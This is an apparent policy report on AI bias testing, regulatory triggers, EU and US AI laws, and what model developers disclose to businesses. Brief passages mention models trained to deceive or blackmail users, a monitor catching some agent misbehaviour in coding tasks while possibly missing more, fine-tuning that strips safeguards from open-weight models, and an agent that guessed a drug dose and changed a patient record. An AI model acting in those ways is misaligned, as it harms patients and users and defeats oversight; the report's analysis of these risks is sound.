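*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash associated elite surnames with high status 62 percentage points more than common ones. But when it assessed applicants with identical evidence, the surname made practically no difference. Across the eight models, stronger associations didn't reliably predict more biased decisions, but there was little bias to predict because the effect on decisions was close to zero in most of the models. The main test also gave each applicant four clear pieces of evidence, whereas a real CV leaves more room for a stereotype to influence the assessment.

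*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared standard bias tests with bedtime stories, user profiles and English exercises written by seven older models. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three standard tests but in only two of nine comparisons on the realistic tasks. Picking a size at random would match the least biased one in three of the nine on average. A model's results on one realistic task also did little to predict its results on another.

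Much of the dispute comes from studies comparing different things and describing all of them as transfer.

| Study | What it compared | Did bias carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | Altered embeddings, often with a different stereotype in the application | Mostly not |
| Katô and Miyao | Altered embeddings, with the same stereotype in the application | In one of two applications |
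| Sivakumar and colleagues | Occupations within a model, with the same sentences | Very strongly |
| Arzaghi and colleagues | A model before and after treatment | Usually, but often weakly |
| Lum and colleagues | Different models on different tasks | No better than chance |

Bias carries over best when the model and the sentences stay the same. A buyer choosing between suppliers has to compare different models on a task that the developers haven't tested, and the last row is closest to that situation. The 2025 studies therefore give developers a good reason to reduce bias in their models, but they don't help a buyer choose a model.

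### What a developer can learn before release

A developer can still get a useful warning from a bias test that resembles the job. The developer can use thousands of CVs, while a small employer may have only a few hundred applicants. With about 3,100 realistic CVs from each group, the developer could measure the gap in average scores to within about 0.05 standard deviations. If it found a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, the selective employer's impact ratio would probably be between 0.60 and 0.74. The developer would then know before anyone applied that such employers were likely to fail the four-fifths rule.

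A test result that shows no bias is much less useful, especially if the test only swaps names. Suppose a model ignores names but marks down CVs with career gaps, which are more common among women. A name-swapping test would find no bias, and the employer could still reject far more women than men. To detect this, the developer needs test CVs that differ in the ways real men's and women's CVs do, and those differences vary by occupation and country.

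For the same reason, a developer can't certify a hiring tool by testing the model. The ratio depends on who applies, what the software firm has changed, where the employer sets the cut-off and whether recruiters follow the scores. Colorado's new act and California's employment regulations both allow for liability based on the actual decisions, which makes sense because a test of the model reveals little about them.

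Current tests also don't justify ranking suppliers by bias unless the differences are very large. Guey and colleagues suggest using much larger tests or combining several of them. Larger tests would make each ranking more stable, but combining tests with opposite results could hide a problem. An average of Mistral Large's scores, for instance, would be a poor guide to how it chooses between candidates. Buyers would do better to test each product on their own job descriptions, with their own cut-offs. Roy and colleagues recommend small pilot studies of this kind to calibrate a tool for each job, but a pilot with 100 applicants from each group would be far too small to measure a selective employer's impact ratio.

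## Regulating capabilities, uses or companies

A hiring tool's impact ratio depends on who applies and where the employer sets the cut-off, but a model's knowledge of virology exists before anyone uses it. A legislature concerned about both has to decide what should bring a company under the law, usually called the trigger. Capability-based regulation covers models that can do certain things or that took a lot of computing power to train. Use-based regulation covers settings such as hiring or medicine, and entity-based regulation covers companies with certain features, such as a large research budget.

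The choice of trigger also affects how much use the law can make of a developer's tests.

### The case for regulating capabilities

Supporters of capability-based rules argue roughly as follows:

1. Some harms, such as an engineered epidemic, are too severe or too hard to trace for the law to wait until somebody causes them.
2. Whether a model could help to cause such a harm depends mainly on capabilities it has before release.
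3. The developer is the only one who can control those capabilities before they spread.
4. The law should therefore put duties on the developers of highly capable models before release.

The best-known bill of this kind is California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The policy analyst Dean Ball also counts the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Samuel Hammond as supporters in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a 2024 post on the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Both say that rules about uses reach much further than rules about the technology. Mowshowitz argues that a laboratory can comply with a technology rule by itself, whereas use rules require checking on everyone.

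Thin evidence that AI makes an engineered epidemic more likely is a reason to require testing. A sceptic can agree that such an epidemic would be terrible and still want evidence that AI raises the risk. In Hong's laboratory trial, beginners with AI models completed the core tasks no more often than beginners without them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) oppose model-based triggers but want regulation to gather evidence before clearly dangerous properties appear. If a model turns out to be dangerous after people have downloaded it, the developer can't recall it.

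It is also unclear how much of the danger lies in the model itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024 that beat many larger ones at maths and coding. It was one of a new kind of model that does better with more time to think before answering. Many copies of a small model working together might be more dangerous than one large model. To account for this, developers can test a model with the tools and thinking time that users could give it.

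However, if a bad test result brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this incentive perverse. The problem largely disappears if the law uses computing power to determine who has to test, and uses the results only to determine what the developer must do next.

The developer is not always the only company that can prevent misuse. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse to make part of a dangerous virus, whatever advice the customer got from a chatbot. These checks are useful, but a customer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders. Once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, nobody controls every copy.

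### The case for regulating uses

The use-based argument starts from the deployment:

1. The risk from an AI system depends on the context in which people use it.
2. The deployer, or the company that builds the product, knows that context, and the developer of the model often doesn't.
3. Duties should fall on whoever has the knowledge needed to carry them out.
4. The law should therefore regulate high-risk uses.

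Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, compare experienced drivers taking large Ford F-150 pickups through a city at 10 mph with teenagers driving small Fiats at 90 mph. The Fiats are more dangerous, although the Fords are more powerful. In the same way, a small model that screens loan applicants could do more harm than a huge one that is never used outside a laboratory.

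Some risks depend much less on context. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if training has made a model prone to deceiving or blackmailing people, its users can do little about it and may be the victims. Frazier and Reddie partly allow for this kind of objection, accepting that computing power can be a rough guide to capability in unusual cases, such as models that help to design organisms, and that it could trigger closer scrutiny.

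A deployer can know the context in which a model is used without knowing much about the model itself. Texas's House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required deployers to write risk-management plans and impact assessments. Ball and Ramakrishnan say the bill would have forced deployers to answer technical questions that even AI researchers might struggle with. A deployer can learn some of what it needs by testing the product on its own records or by demanding information from its supplier. Frazier and Reddie propose that developers disclose what data they trained on, which would shift much of the work back to developers.

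A use-based law can also become very broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the Texas bill might have required an impact assessment from a business that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. Better drafting would exclude most such cases. Colorado's new act, for example, covers only technology that materially influences a decision.

Rules about particular uses are harder to apply to general-purpose models. The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medicine and safety, and Ball noticed in 2024 that GPT-4o could infer emotions for anyone who pointed a phone camera at a face. Ball preferred "conduct-level regulation", which applies the same laws against fraud or discrimination whether or not somebody used AI. Under that approach, a rejected applicant has the same discrimination claim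 either way, and nobody has to keep a list of AI uses up to date.

### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan's own proposal concerns only the most advanced AI. Their argument can be set out like this:

1. Triggers based on a model's technical features go out of date quickly.
2. Many of the risks come from everything a company does, and not just from the properties of one model.
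3. A small number of large companies develop the most advanced AI, and their spending identifies them more reliably.
4. The law should therefore apply to large AI developers as companies.

Their sample text covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing broadly capable AI.

Technical triggers have a poor record. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes how the United States once restricted supercomputer exports based on how many operations per second the machines could theoretically perform. Ordinary computers improved so fast that the Clinton administration had to keep raising the limit. The measure later became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best".

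A limit on training compute could also miss dangerous models. Suppose better methods let developers reach the same performance each year with a third of the previous year's computation. They could then match a 2024 model that took 10²⁶ operations to train using about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026 and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2027. The 2027 model would be just as capable but fall below both SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ and the EU's of 10²⁵.

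A spending threshold goes out of date too. A company that spends $300 million on AI and doubles its budget every year would pass $1 billion within two years, whether or not it was near the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that companies change more slowly than models do, and that legislators find budgets easier to follow than training methods. That seems right, but the threshold would still need updating, though less often.

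Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples of company-wide risks include a foreign government stealing a secret training method and an employee sabotaging safety systems. No test of a finished model would reveal either. But a law can use a model to decide which companies it covers and then regulate the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this as a sensible intermediate step, but warn that a trigger based on models would still go out of date.

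The hardest problem for Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is small companies. A developer that spends far less than $1 billion might still build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They argue that the largest developers would still create distinctive risks that need their own rules, which is probably true but leaves the smaller developer's model unregulated. They are less worried about large companies splitting their budgets to avoid the threshold, because courts already know how to treat related companies as one and such a small industry would be easy to watch.

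### Many functions, and the duties that follow

A trigger only determines which companies are covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what those companies should have to do, with options ranging from publishing information to undergoing inspections like those at nuclear plants.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, focus on that second choice. They compare a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife. Nobody can list everything people will do with such a model, so a regulator can't prescribe a safe design in detail or set a performance standard for every use. For example, a model that takes restaurant orders may seem harmless until the owner also lets it answer questions about life-threatening allergies.

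They think performance standards could work where a general-purpose model is used for a single job, such as answering medical questions. For everything else, they favour management-based regulation of both developers and users, with outside audits. A developer would have to gather information about its model's likely uses, test for the problems it identified, and let users report others.

This argument works with any of the three triggers. It also requires less of upstream tests, since the developer would use them to find and reduce problems and wouldn't have to prove that nobody will come to harm. But like any process duty, this one doesn't guarantee a safe product.

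### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has one set of rules for uses and another for models. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists exam scoring, credit scoring and CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses. The company that sells such a system under its own name must test it before release, against measures set in advance to suit the system's intended purpose. For CV-sorting software, that company is normally the recruitment-software firm.

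The EU postponed these duties with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
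| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. A recruitment-software firm that wants to start testing now therefore has no official standard for measuring bias. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only postponed the problem, because it left largely in place the demands on high-risk systems that Raposo considers excessive.

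#### Systemic risk

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have been enforceable since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Every developer must, for example, document its model for the companies that build on it. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models and reduce the risks.

The act defines systemic risk largely by its effects. Under *Article 3*, in the Commission's online text, it is a risk that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The impact can come from the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to matters such as public health, safety or fundamental rights.

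But nobody has to show any such effect before the duties apply. Under Article 51, a model is in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also add a model to the category, considering factors such as its number of users.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under a literal reading, a model can lose this status when a competitor releases a better one, even though the first model has not become any safer. The compute threshold stays at 10²⁵ until the Commission changes it. The two measures can therefore diverge, as the capability standard rises every year and training runs above the threshold become routine.

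A developer can contest the classification by showing from its model's capabilities that the model doesn't present a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Upstream tests are well suited to this because the developer has to compare its model with the most advanced ones, which benchmarks do fairly well, not predict how many people will be harmed.

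The act's preamble goes further, stating in Recital 111 that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the associated systemic risk. The evidence that benchmarks can predict risk is weak. The recital also acknowledges that people may understand a model's full capabilities better after its release.

The Commission can update both the compute threshold and the list of high-risk uses, and must review the list every year. This partly addresses the complaint that thresholds go out of date, if the Commission acts quickly enough.

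### California and New York

SB 1047 would have covered developers based on the models they built, and defined their duties partly by outcomes. Developers would have had to publish safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued for damages if a developer's failure to take care led to such a harm.

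Legislators rewrote the trigger as the bill progressed, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares two versions. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. To keep up with more efficient training, it also covered any others that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computation. The final version dropped this comparison and added a minimum training cost of $100 million to spare cheaper models. If a training run costs $150 million and the price of computation falls by 30% a year, the same run would cost about $74 million two years later. The final version would then not cover the resulting model, even though it would be just as capable.

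Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected in his veto message that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The second objection is the use-based argument, which has less force against a bill about mass casualties than it would against one about hiring.

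A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which is mainly about transparency. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law defines a catastrophic risk by its possible effects, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

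SB 53 therefore regulates companies as well as models, though revenue is an odd basis for deciding which companies have the heavier duties. A laboratory that spent billions on research before selling anything would be well above Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold but would not have those duties.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to SB 53.

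Both state laws require a developer to describe its assessments accurately and do what its framework promises, so it can comply using the tests it already runs. Neither law requires it to prove that a catastrophe won't happen, which it couldn't do. SB 1047 wouldn't have required proof either, but it would have let a court examine, after a disaster, whether the testing had been good enough.

### The federal proposals

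As of 4 December 2026, Congress was considering three main proposals on advanced AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. It began as part of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The version introduced in July set different duties for developers of different sizes, and its sponsors wanted uniform national rules instead of differing state laws (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Representative Lori Trahan, one of the original cosponsors, has since revised the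 bill.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Upstream tests matter most under this bill, because the regulator would have no deployments to study at that stage. It could reasonably refuse approval because a model gave testers working instructions for a weapon, but it would have much less basis for approving a model as safe to use in hiring.

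The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This duty is defined by outcomes, but it should be easier to apply than a general duty to prevent harm, because an investigator can often establish afterwards what a model did.

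### Four cases

The three approaches lead to different demands for evidence, and upstream tests can meet only some of them.

| Case | What upstream tests can show | Approach that most needs this evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Whether the model can give dangerous help | Capability-based |
| Biased hiring | The gap in scores on realistic CVs, but not an employer's impact ratio | Use-based, as part of the evidence |
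| Companion chatbot run by its developer | How often it gives harmful replies, but not the effects over months | Use-based |
| Open-weight model modified by a stranger | What the model can do without its safeguards | Capability-based |

#### Help with a biological weapon

Use-based rules are weakest against biological weapons. Making one is already a crime, and someone planning to do so won't comply with a requirement to file an impact assessment. Capability-based rules require evidence about what the model can do, which the developer can collect through expert red teams and trials with volunteers. These tests would give convincing evidence that a model has a dangerous capability, but much weaker evidence that it lacks one.

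An entity-based law could require a large developer to run the same tests and protect the model from theft. But it might miss a small company that trains a specialised biology model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with this by setting a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the figure for other models. That threshold is still only a guess about which models are dangerous, so it makes more sense to use it to decide which models to test than which to ban.

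#### Biased hiring

A compute threshold is almost irrelevant to hiring, because a small model can discriminate as easily as a large one. An entity-based law would cover the largest developers, but probably not firms that sell recruitment software or the employers that use it.

Use-based rules cover both the firm that sells a CV-ranking tool and the employer that uses it, which together hold most of the evidence. The model's developer can add only an estimate of the gap in scores. Under the AI Act, an employer that turns a general chatbot into a CV ranker may take on the seller's duties. It would then need to do the seller's testing itself, probably with far fewer CVs and less expertise.

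#### A companion chatbot run by its developer

A developer that also runs the product knows the context and controls the model, so the usual argument about who should have the duty mostly does not apply. A use-based rule for companion chatbots could require a deployment simulation before each release and limit the rate of replies that encourage emotional dependence.

The other approaches could easily miss a companion app. It doesn't need an especially capable model, and a company can have millions of lonely users without spending $1 billion a year on research. The EU's use-based rules don't cover it well either, because companionship isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The act bans AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, but an app could pass every test for manipulation and still leave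 some users worse off.

#### An open-weight model modified by a stranger

If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, someone else can fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Tests of how often the original model refused are then of very little use for predicting how the modified one will behave, but tests of what the original could do remain useful because the fine-tuning leaves its knowledge in place.

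The developer can prepare for this by removing the safeguards itself and testing the model without them. OpenAI did so in 2025 before it released its GPT-OSS models, and also trained one of them to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. A capability-based rule could require such a test for every powerful open-weight model, and an entity-based rule could require it from large developers.

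It is much harder to put the duty on an outsider who modifies the model. SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer's duty of care would have extended to the modified version. By a standard formula, fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens (fragments of words) takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly a seven-millionth of the compute threshold. The EU's guidelines similarly count someone who modifies a model as its developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

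Use-based rules can reach a stranger who sells the modified model as a hiring tool, but they are little help against one who publishes it anonymously. The original developer's tests may not be enough in that case either, because the stranger could add new data or connect the model to specialised tools, giving it capabilities that the developer had no reason to test for.

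## What developers tell the businesses that build on their models

A recruitment-software firm can test its CV ranker without help from the developer of the underlying model. But if it finds that women score lower than men, it may not be able to tell whether the gap comes from the model, its own fine-tuning or the instructions it wrote. The developer may be able to narrow down the cause, and may know of failures the firm hasn't thought to look for.

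An average error rate wouldn't help a business much. In an invented example, a developer reports that its model plays down urgent symptoms in 2% of the test conversations that involve them. The error rate is 1.5% in English, which makes up 95% of the test, and 11.5% in Polish, which makes up the other 5%. A health company in Warsaw that relied on the average would expect 20 bad answers per 1,000 urgent conversations and get 115. The developer could have warned the company, because if the test contained 10,000 urgent conversations, the 500 in Polish would be enough to put the Polish error rate between about 9% and 14%.

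The company also needs to know the test conditions, including the version of the model, its standing instructions, its tools and filters, and who graded the answers. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, suggests a similar list for suppliers of high-risk AI products. It covers average performance, how performance varies between contexts and over time, what can make it worse, and how the supplier measured it. (The paper comes from a think tank, and members including Apple and Microsoft gave the project support or input.)

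### What EU law entitles a customer to

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must give information to companies that intend to build on it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this information should enable those companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the act. An employer that buys a finished hiring tool isn't one of these companies, so the employer relies on what the seller passes on.

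According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Annex XII*, the information the act requires developers to give businesses that build on their models includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture, number of parameters and licence. The developer must also describe the data it used for training, testing and validation. The list doesn't include test results, so a customer could learn what kind of data the developer tested the model on without learning how well the model performed.

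Developers can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of the code, has no field for test results. Only regulators can see some of the useful items on the form, and only on request. These include two that a recruitment-software firm would want: the languages and subject areas of the training data, and any methods the developer used to address bias in it. Developers of models with systemic risk must also document their evaluation results, but for the EU's AI Office, not for customers.

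The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) is most useful to customers because it lets them request more information. Developers that sign it must normally answer within 14 days if a customer needs the information to understand the model's relevant limitations or to comply with the act. The recruitment-software firm has a good argument for requesting test results for each group, because its technical documentation must state how accurate the product is for the groups it will be used on. But the developer can protect its trade secrets, and the code doesn't require it to run a test it hasn't done.

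Signatories must also update the documentation when the model changes, and keep old versions until ten years after the model's release. Under the Product Liability Directive, a patient's right to compensation expires ten years after the symptom checker launches. If the symptom checker launches a year after the model, the developer could discard the documentation a year before that right expires.

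#### Article 25

Article 25 of the AI Act, which the EU strengthened in July 2026, adds duties when AI ends up in a high-risk product. A company that turns a general chatbot into a CV ranker counts as the provider of a high-risk system. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the chatbot's original provider must then give that company technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and allow it technical access for testing. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring evidence that a customer can use. But these duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

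When a company builds a high-risk product directly on a model, it and the model's developer must agree in writing on what information, access and help the developer will provide. The article leaves the details to them, so a small firm may have to accept the developer's standard terms. The rule also covers developers of free, open-source general-purpose models, who may not know who has downloaded their models.

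The developer and the firm often have no contract, because the firm bought the model as part of another company's product. Schnurr recommends that each supplier collect information from its own supplier and pass it down, but acknowledges that Article 25 barely covers these earlier links in the supply chain. Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk product. That would probably exclude a developer that sold the firm an ordinary API account, much as Colorado's new act excludes component makers that don't know how customers use their components.

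| What the company needs | What EU law provides |
|---|---|
| Uses that the developer permits | Annex XII requires the acceptable use policy |
| Known limitations and failure modes | Article 53 requires enough information to understand limitations; Article 25 is more specific but has an opt-out |
| Error rates for its task, by language or group | Nothing specific; it can ask |
| Test conditions | Nothing specific; it can ask |
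| Effect of fine-tuning or new instructions | Nothing specific; it can ask or use any access it has to run tests |
| Changes between versions | The code requires updated documentation |

None of these rules expressly requires test results in a form that a deployer can use. A strict regulator could argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without such results, but the wording is loose enough that a developer could disagree. Article 25 is also one of the postponed high-risk rules, so it won't help a recruitment-software firm before December 2027, and it won't help the maker of the companion chatbot at all.

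### Reading a system card as a customer

Developers publish many of their test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of replies contain harassment. The maker of the companion chatbot could use that figure as a rough starting point. If its product sent 100,000 replies a day, about 56 would contain harassment before any filtering. But a companion with its own personality might behave quite differently from ChatGPT.

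For the health company, the same figure suggests that the model will rarely verbally abuse patients, but it does not indicate how often the model will tell someone with chest pain to rest. The figure is even less useful to the employer, because applicants never see the model's replies and a ranking can be discriminatory without containing an offensive word.

The card for GPT-6 Astra is more relevant to a business that wants an AI agent. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, a monitor flagged the model for serious misbehaviour about once every 1,600 tasks, less than half as often as it flagged the earlier model. A software company with similar work could reasonably use that comparison, although the monitor may have missed some misbehaviour. A hospital that wants an agent to update patients' records can't use it to infer how often the agent would change the wrong record.

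To apply either result to its own product, a customer would need to know which languages the test covered and what instructions the model had. The customer would also need to know how the rate changed with different instructions, after fine-tuning and in later versions of the model.

#### How much developers publish

Customers often can't get enough detail from public documents about how a model was tested. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of transparency in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They found that developers usually publish many evaluations but often say little about the methods, and don't give outsiders enough detail to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Without that information, a hospital can't tell whether a high score on medical questions reflects medical knowledge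 or exposure to the answers.

According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of the fall comes from stricter standards and the addition of companies that scored badly, but most of the companies scored in both years also did worse, and Meta's score halved. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit their own reports, down from 74%.

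The index measures what developers tell the public, so a paying customer may know more. Google and OpenAI were among six companies that scored zero for basic model information, which includes size and architecture. Annex XII requires developers to give customers some of the same information privately. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Demand from business customers may explain their high scores, though three companies are too few to show it. The index assessed models that are no longer current, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

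### When a ban on a use is a warning

Suppose a chatbot's terms of use forbid ranking job applicants. An employer that reads them learns that it should look for another product. If an employer ignores them, it takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. Because of the opt-out in Article 25, it also loses its right to the chatbot provider's documentation and technical access, which it could have used to show that it meets those duties.

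That result is fair to an employer that ignored a clear instruction, but it doesn't help the applicants, who never agreed to the terms and may not know which software ranked them.

A ban on a use is much more informative if the developer explains it. If a developer tells employers not to rank applicants with its model because scores changed with the applicant's surname in tests, they know what to check in the next product they consider. Without an explanation, a ban on employment uses could mean that the developer found bias, never tested for it, or wants to avoid the paperwork. In the last two cases, the ban mostly moves the duty to the deployer.

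Terms can also permit a use only if a person reviews every output. In the triage service, the nurse is then responsible for catching the model's errors. The condition is more useful if the developer also discloses what kinds of errors the model makes and how often, because the health company can then decide how many nurses it needs and what to train them to notice.

Schnurr argues that developers should be free to exclude high-risk uses, but that an exclusion shouldn't count if a developer that is party to a contract for a high-risk product markets its model for that use, or knows about the use and accepts it. This is a sensible safeguard against bans that nobody intends to enforce. Article 25 doesn't state this condition explicitly, and its opt-out requires only that the provider has "clearly specified" the restriction. The written-agreement rule for models has no such opt-out, so it is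 unclear how far a developer can avoid that duty through its terms.

### Do test results survive modification?

Even complete results describe the model only as the developer tested it. The study of warm language models described earlier showed that fine-tuning can increase medical errors while benchmark scores stay about the same. Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which further training made a chat model less likely to refuse harmful requests, sometimes even when the new training data was harmless. Studies from 2025 found the same problem in AI agents.

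The results of Plaut's own experiment were more mixed. In its 144 tasks, an AI agent works with simulated tools. Most of the tasks are legitimate requests that are easy to carry out dangerously. Plaut used two other AI models as judges to score the attempts for safety from 0 to 3. With one of the judges, the 19 models tested that have publicly available weights averaged between 1.2 and 1.8, while OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 2.6.

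One task asked the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but didn't specify the new dose. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and changed the record. A hospital could have seen excellent results from tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests, but those tests wouldn't have covered this failure, because the request was legitimate and the model had no access to records until somebody connected it.

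Plaut then trained four of the models to act more safely, and afterwards trained them again to be more helpful. The models kept an average of 84% of the safety gain, measured against a model trained only to be helpful, and individual models kept between 64% and all of it. For example, if a model trained only for helpfulness scored 1.5 and one trained only for safety scored 2.5, a model trained for safety and then helpfulness would score about 2.3.

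This is good evidence against assuming that fine-tuning always destroys safety training, but it comes from one benchmark, one training method and four fairly small models. Plaut also hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. The studies support the claim that fine-tuning or added tools can invalidate a developer's results, but they don't let a customer predict whether its own changes will do so.

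The customer therefore has to test the modified model again. A developer could make this much easier by sharing the test questions and grading instructions along with the score. The health company could then run the same test before and after fine-tuning to see the effect of its changes. The developer would need to share the questions in confidence, because a test loses much of its value once its questions get into training data.

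### The case against fuller disclosure

Developers have reasonable objections to telling customers more. Schnurr notes that they may consider performance data commercially sensitive because competitors could exploit it. This is a weak reason to withhold average scores, which developers already publish when they announce a model, but a stronger reason to withhold detailed results that reveal how a developer trained the model or where it is weakest. A confidentiality agreement would often be enough to protect these results. For the most sensitive material, Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party could check the evidence and report to the customer. Article 25 doesn't explicitly provide for this, but the companies could write it into their contract.

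Privacy law limits the data developers can share from bias tests. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets developers of AI models use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It doesn't require them to do so, and they can't pass the data to anyone else. A recruitment-software firm could therefore receive error rates by ethnic group, but not the personal records used to calculate them.

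Some information could also help attackers, and the developer should restrict a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. That risk doesn't justify withholding how often the model plays down chest pain in Polish-language conversations.

The hardest objection to answer is that a general-purpose model has unlimited uses. No developer can measure error rates for every job, language and group, and a developer with thousands of customers can't run a separate study for each one. But it doesn't need to know anything about its customers to describe the conditions of the tests it has run, as on the card that Raman and colleagues propose. It can also publish results by language where its samples are large enough. Customers would still have to test their own products, but they would know which of the developer's results they could reasonably start from.

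Individual requests would still take a lot of work to answer. Schnurr warns that many broad questions could delay answers to legitimate ones, and suggests that customers should be entitled to more information the more the model affects their product's risks. By that standard, the recruitment-software firm could ask for a lot, because the model produces the ranking, while a firm that used the same model only to translate its help pages could ask for very little.

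Schnurr also warns that developers may refuse to supply high-risk products if the duties are too uncertain or too heavy, which could deprive patients of useful medical tools. The opt-out makes refusal easy for general chatbot providers. But a developer that wants to sell to hospitals has a commercial reason to answer their questions. Preparing a standard set of results once for each version would cost it far less than negotiating with every hospital separately.

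## Monitoring after release and reporting back

Once the symptom checker is in use, evidence of its real effects accumulates in several places. The developer may have a record of its model telling someone with chest pain to rest. The health company knows which patient had that conversation, and a hospital knows that a man arrived that night with a heart attack. None of the three can tell from its own records that these are the same case.

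### Who can see what

| Who | What they can usually see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Prompts and replies on its own services, and other companies' traffic where contracts allow | What people did afterwards |
| Deployer | Whole conversations or applications, its own decisions, complaints | What happened after people left, and why the model answered as it did |
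| Hospitals and courts | Injuries and claims | Which model was involved, and how many people used it safely |
| Affected people | What happened to them | How the product treated everyone else |

The employer is in a better position to monitor outcomes than the health company, because rejections happen within its own process, while the health company's records stop when the patient closes the app.

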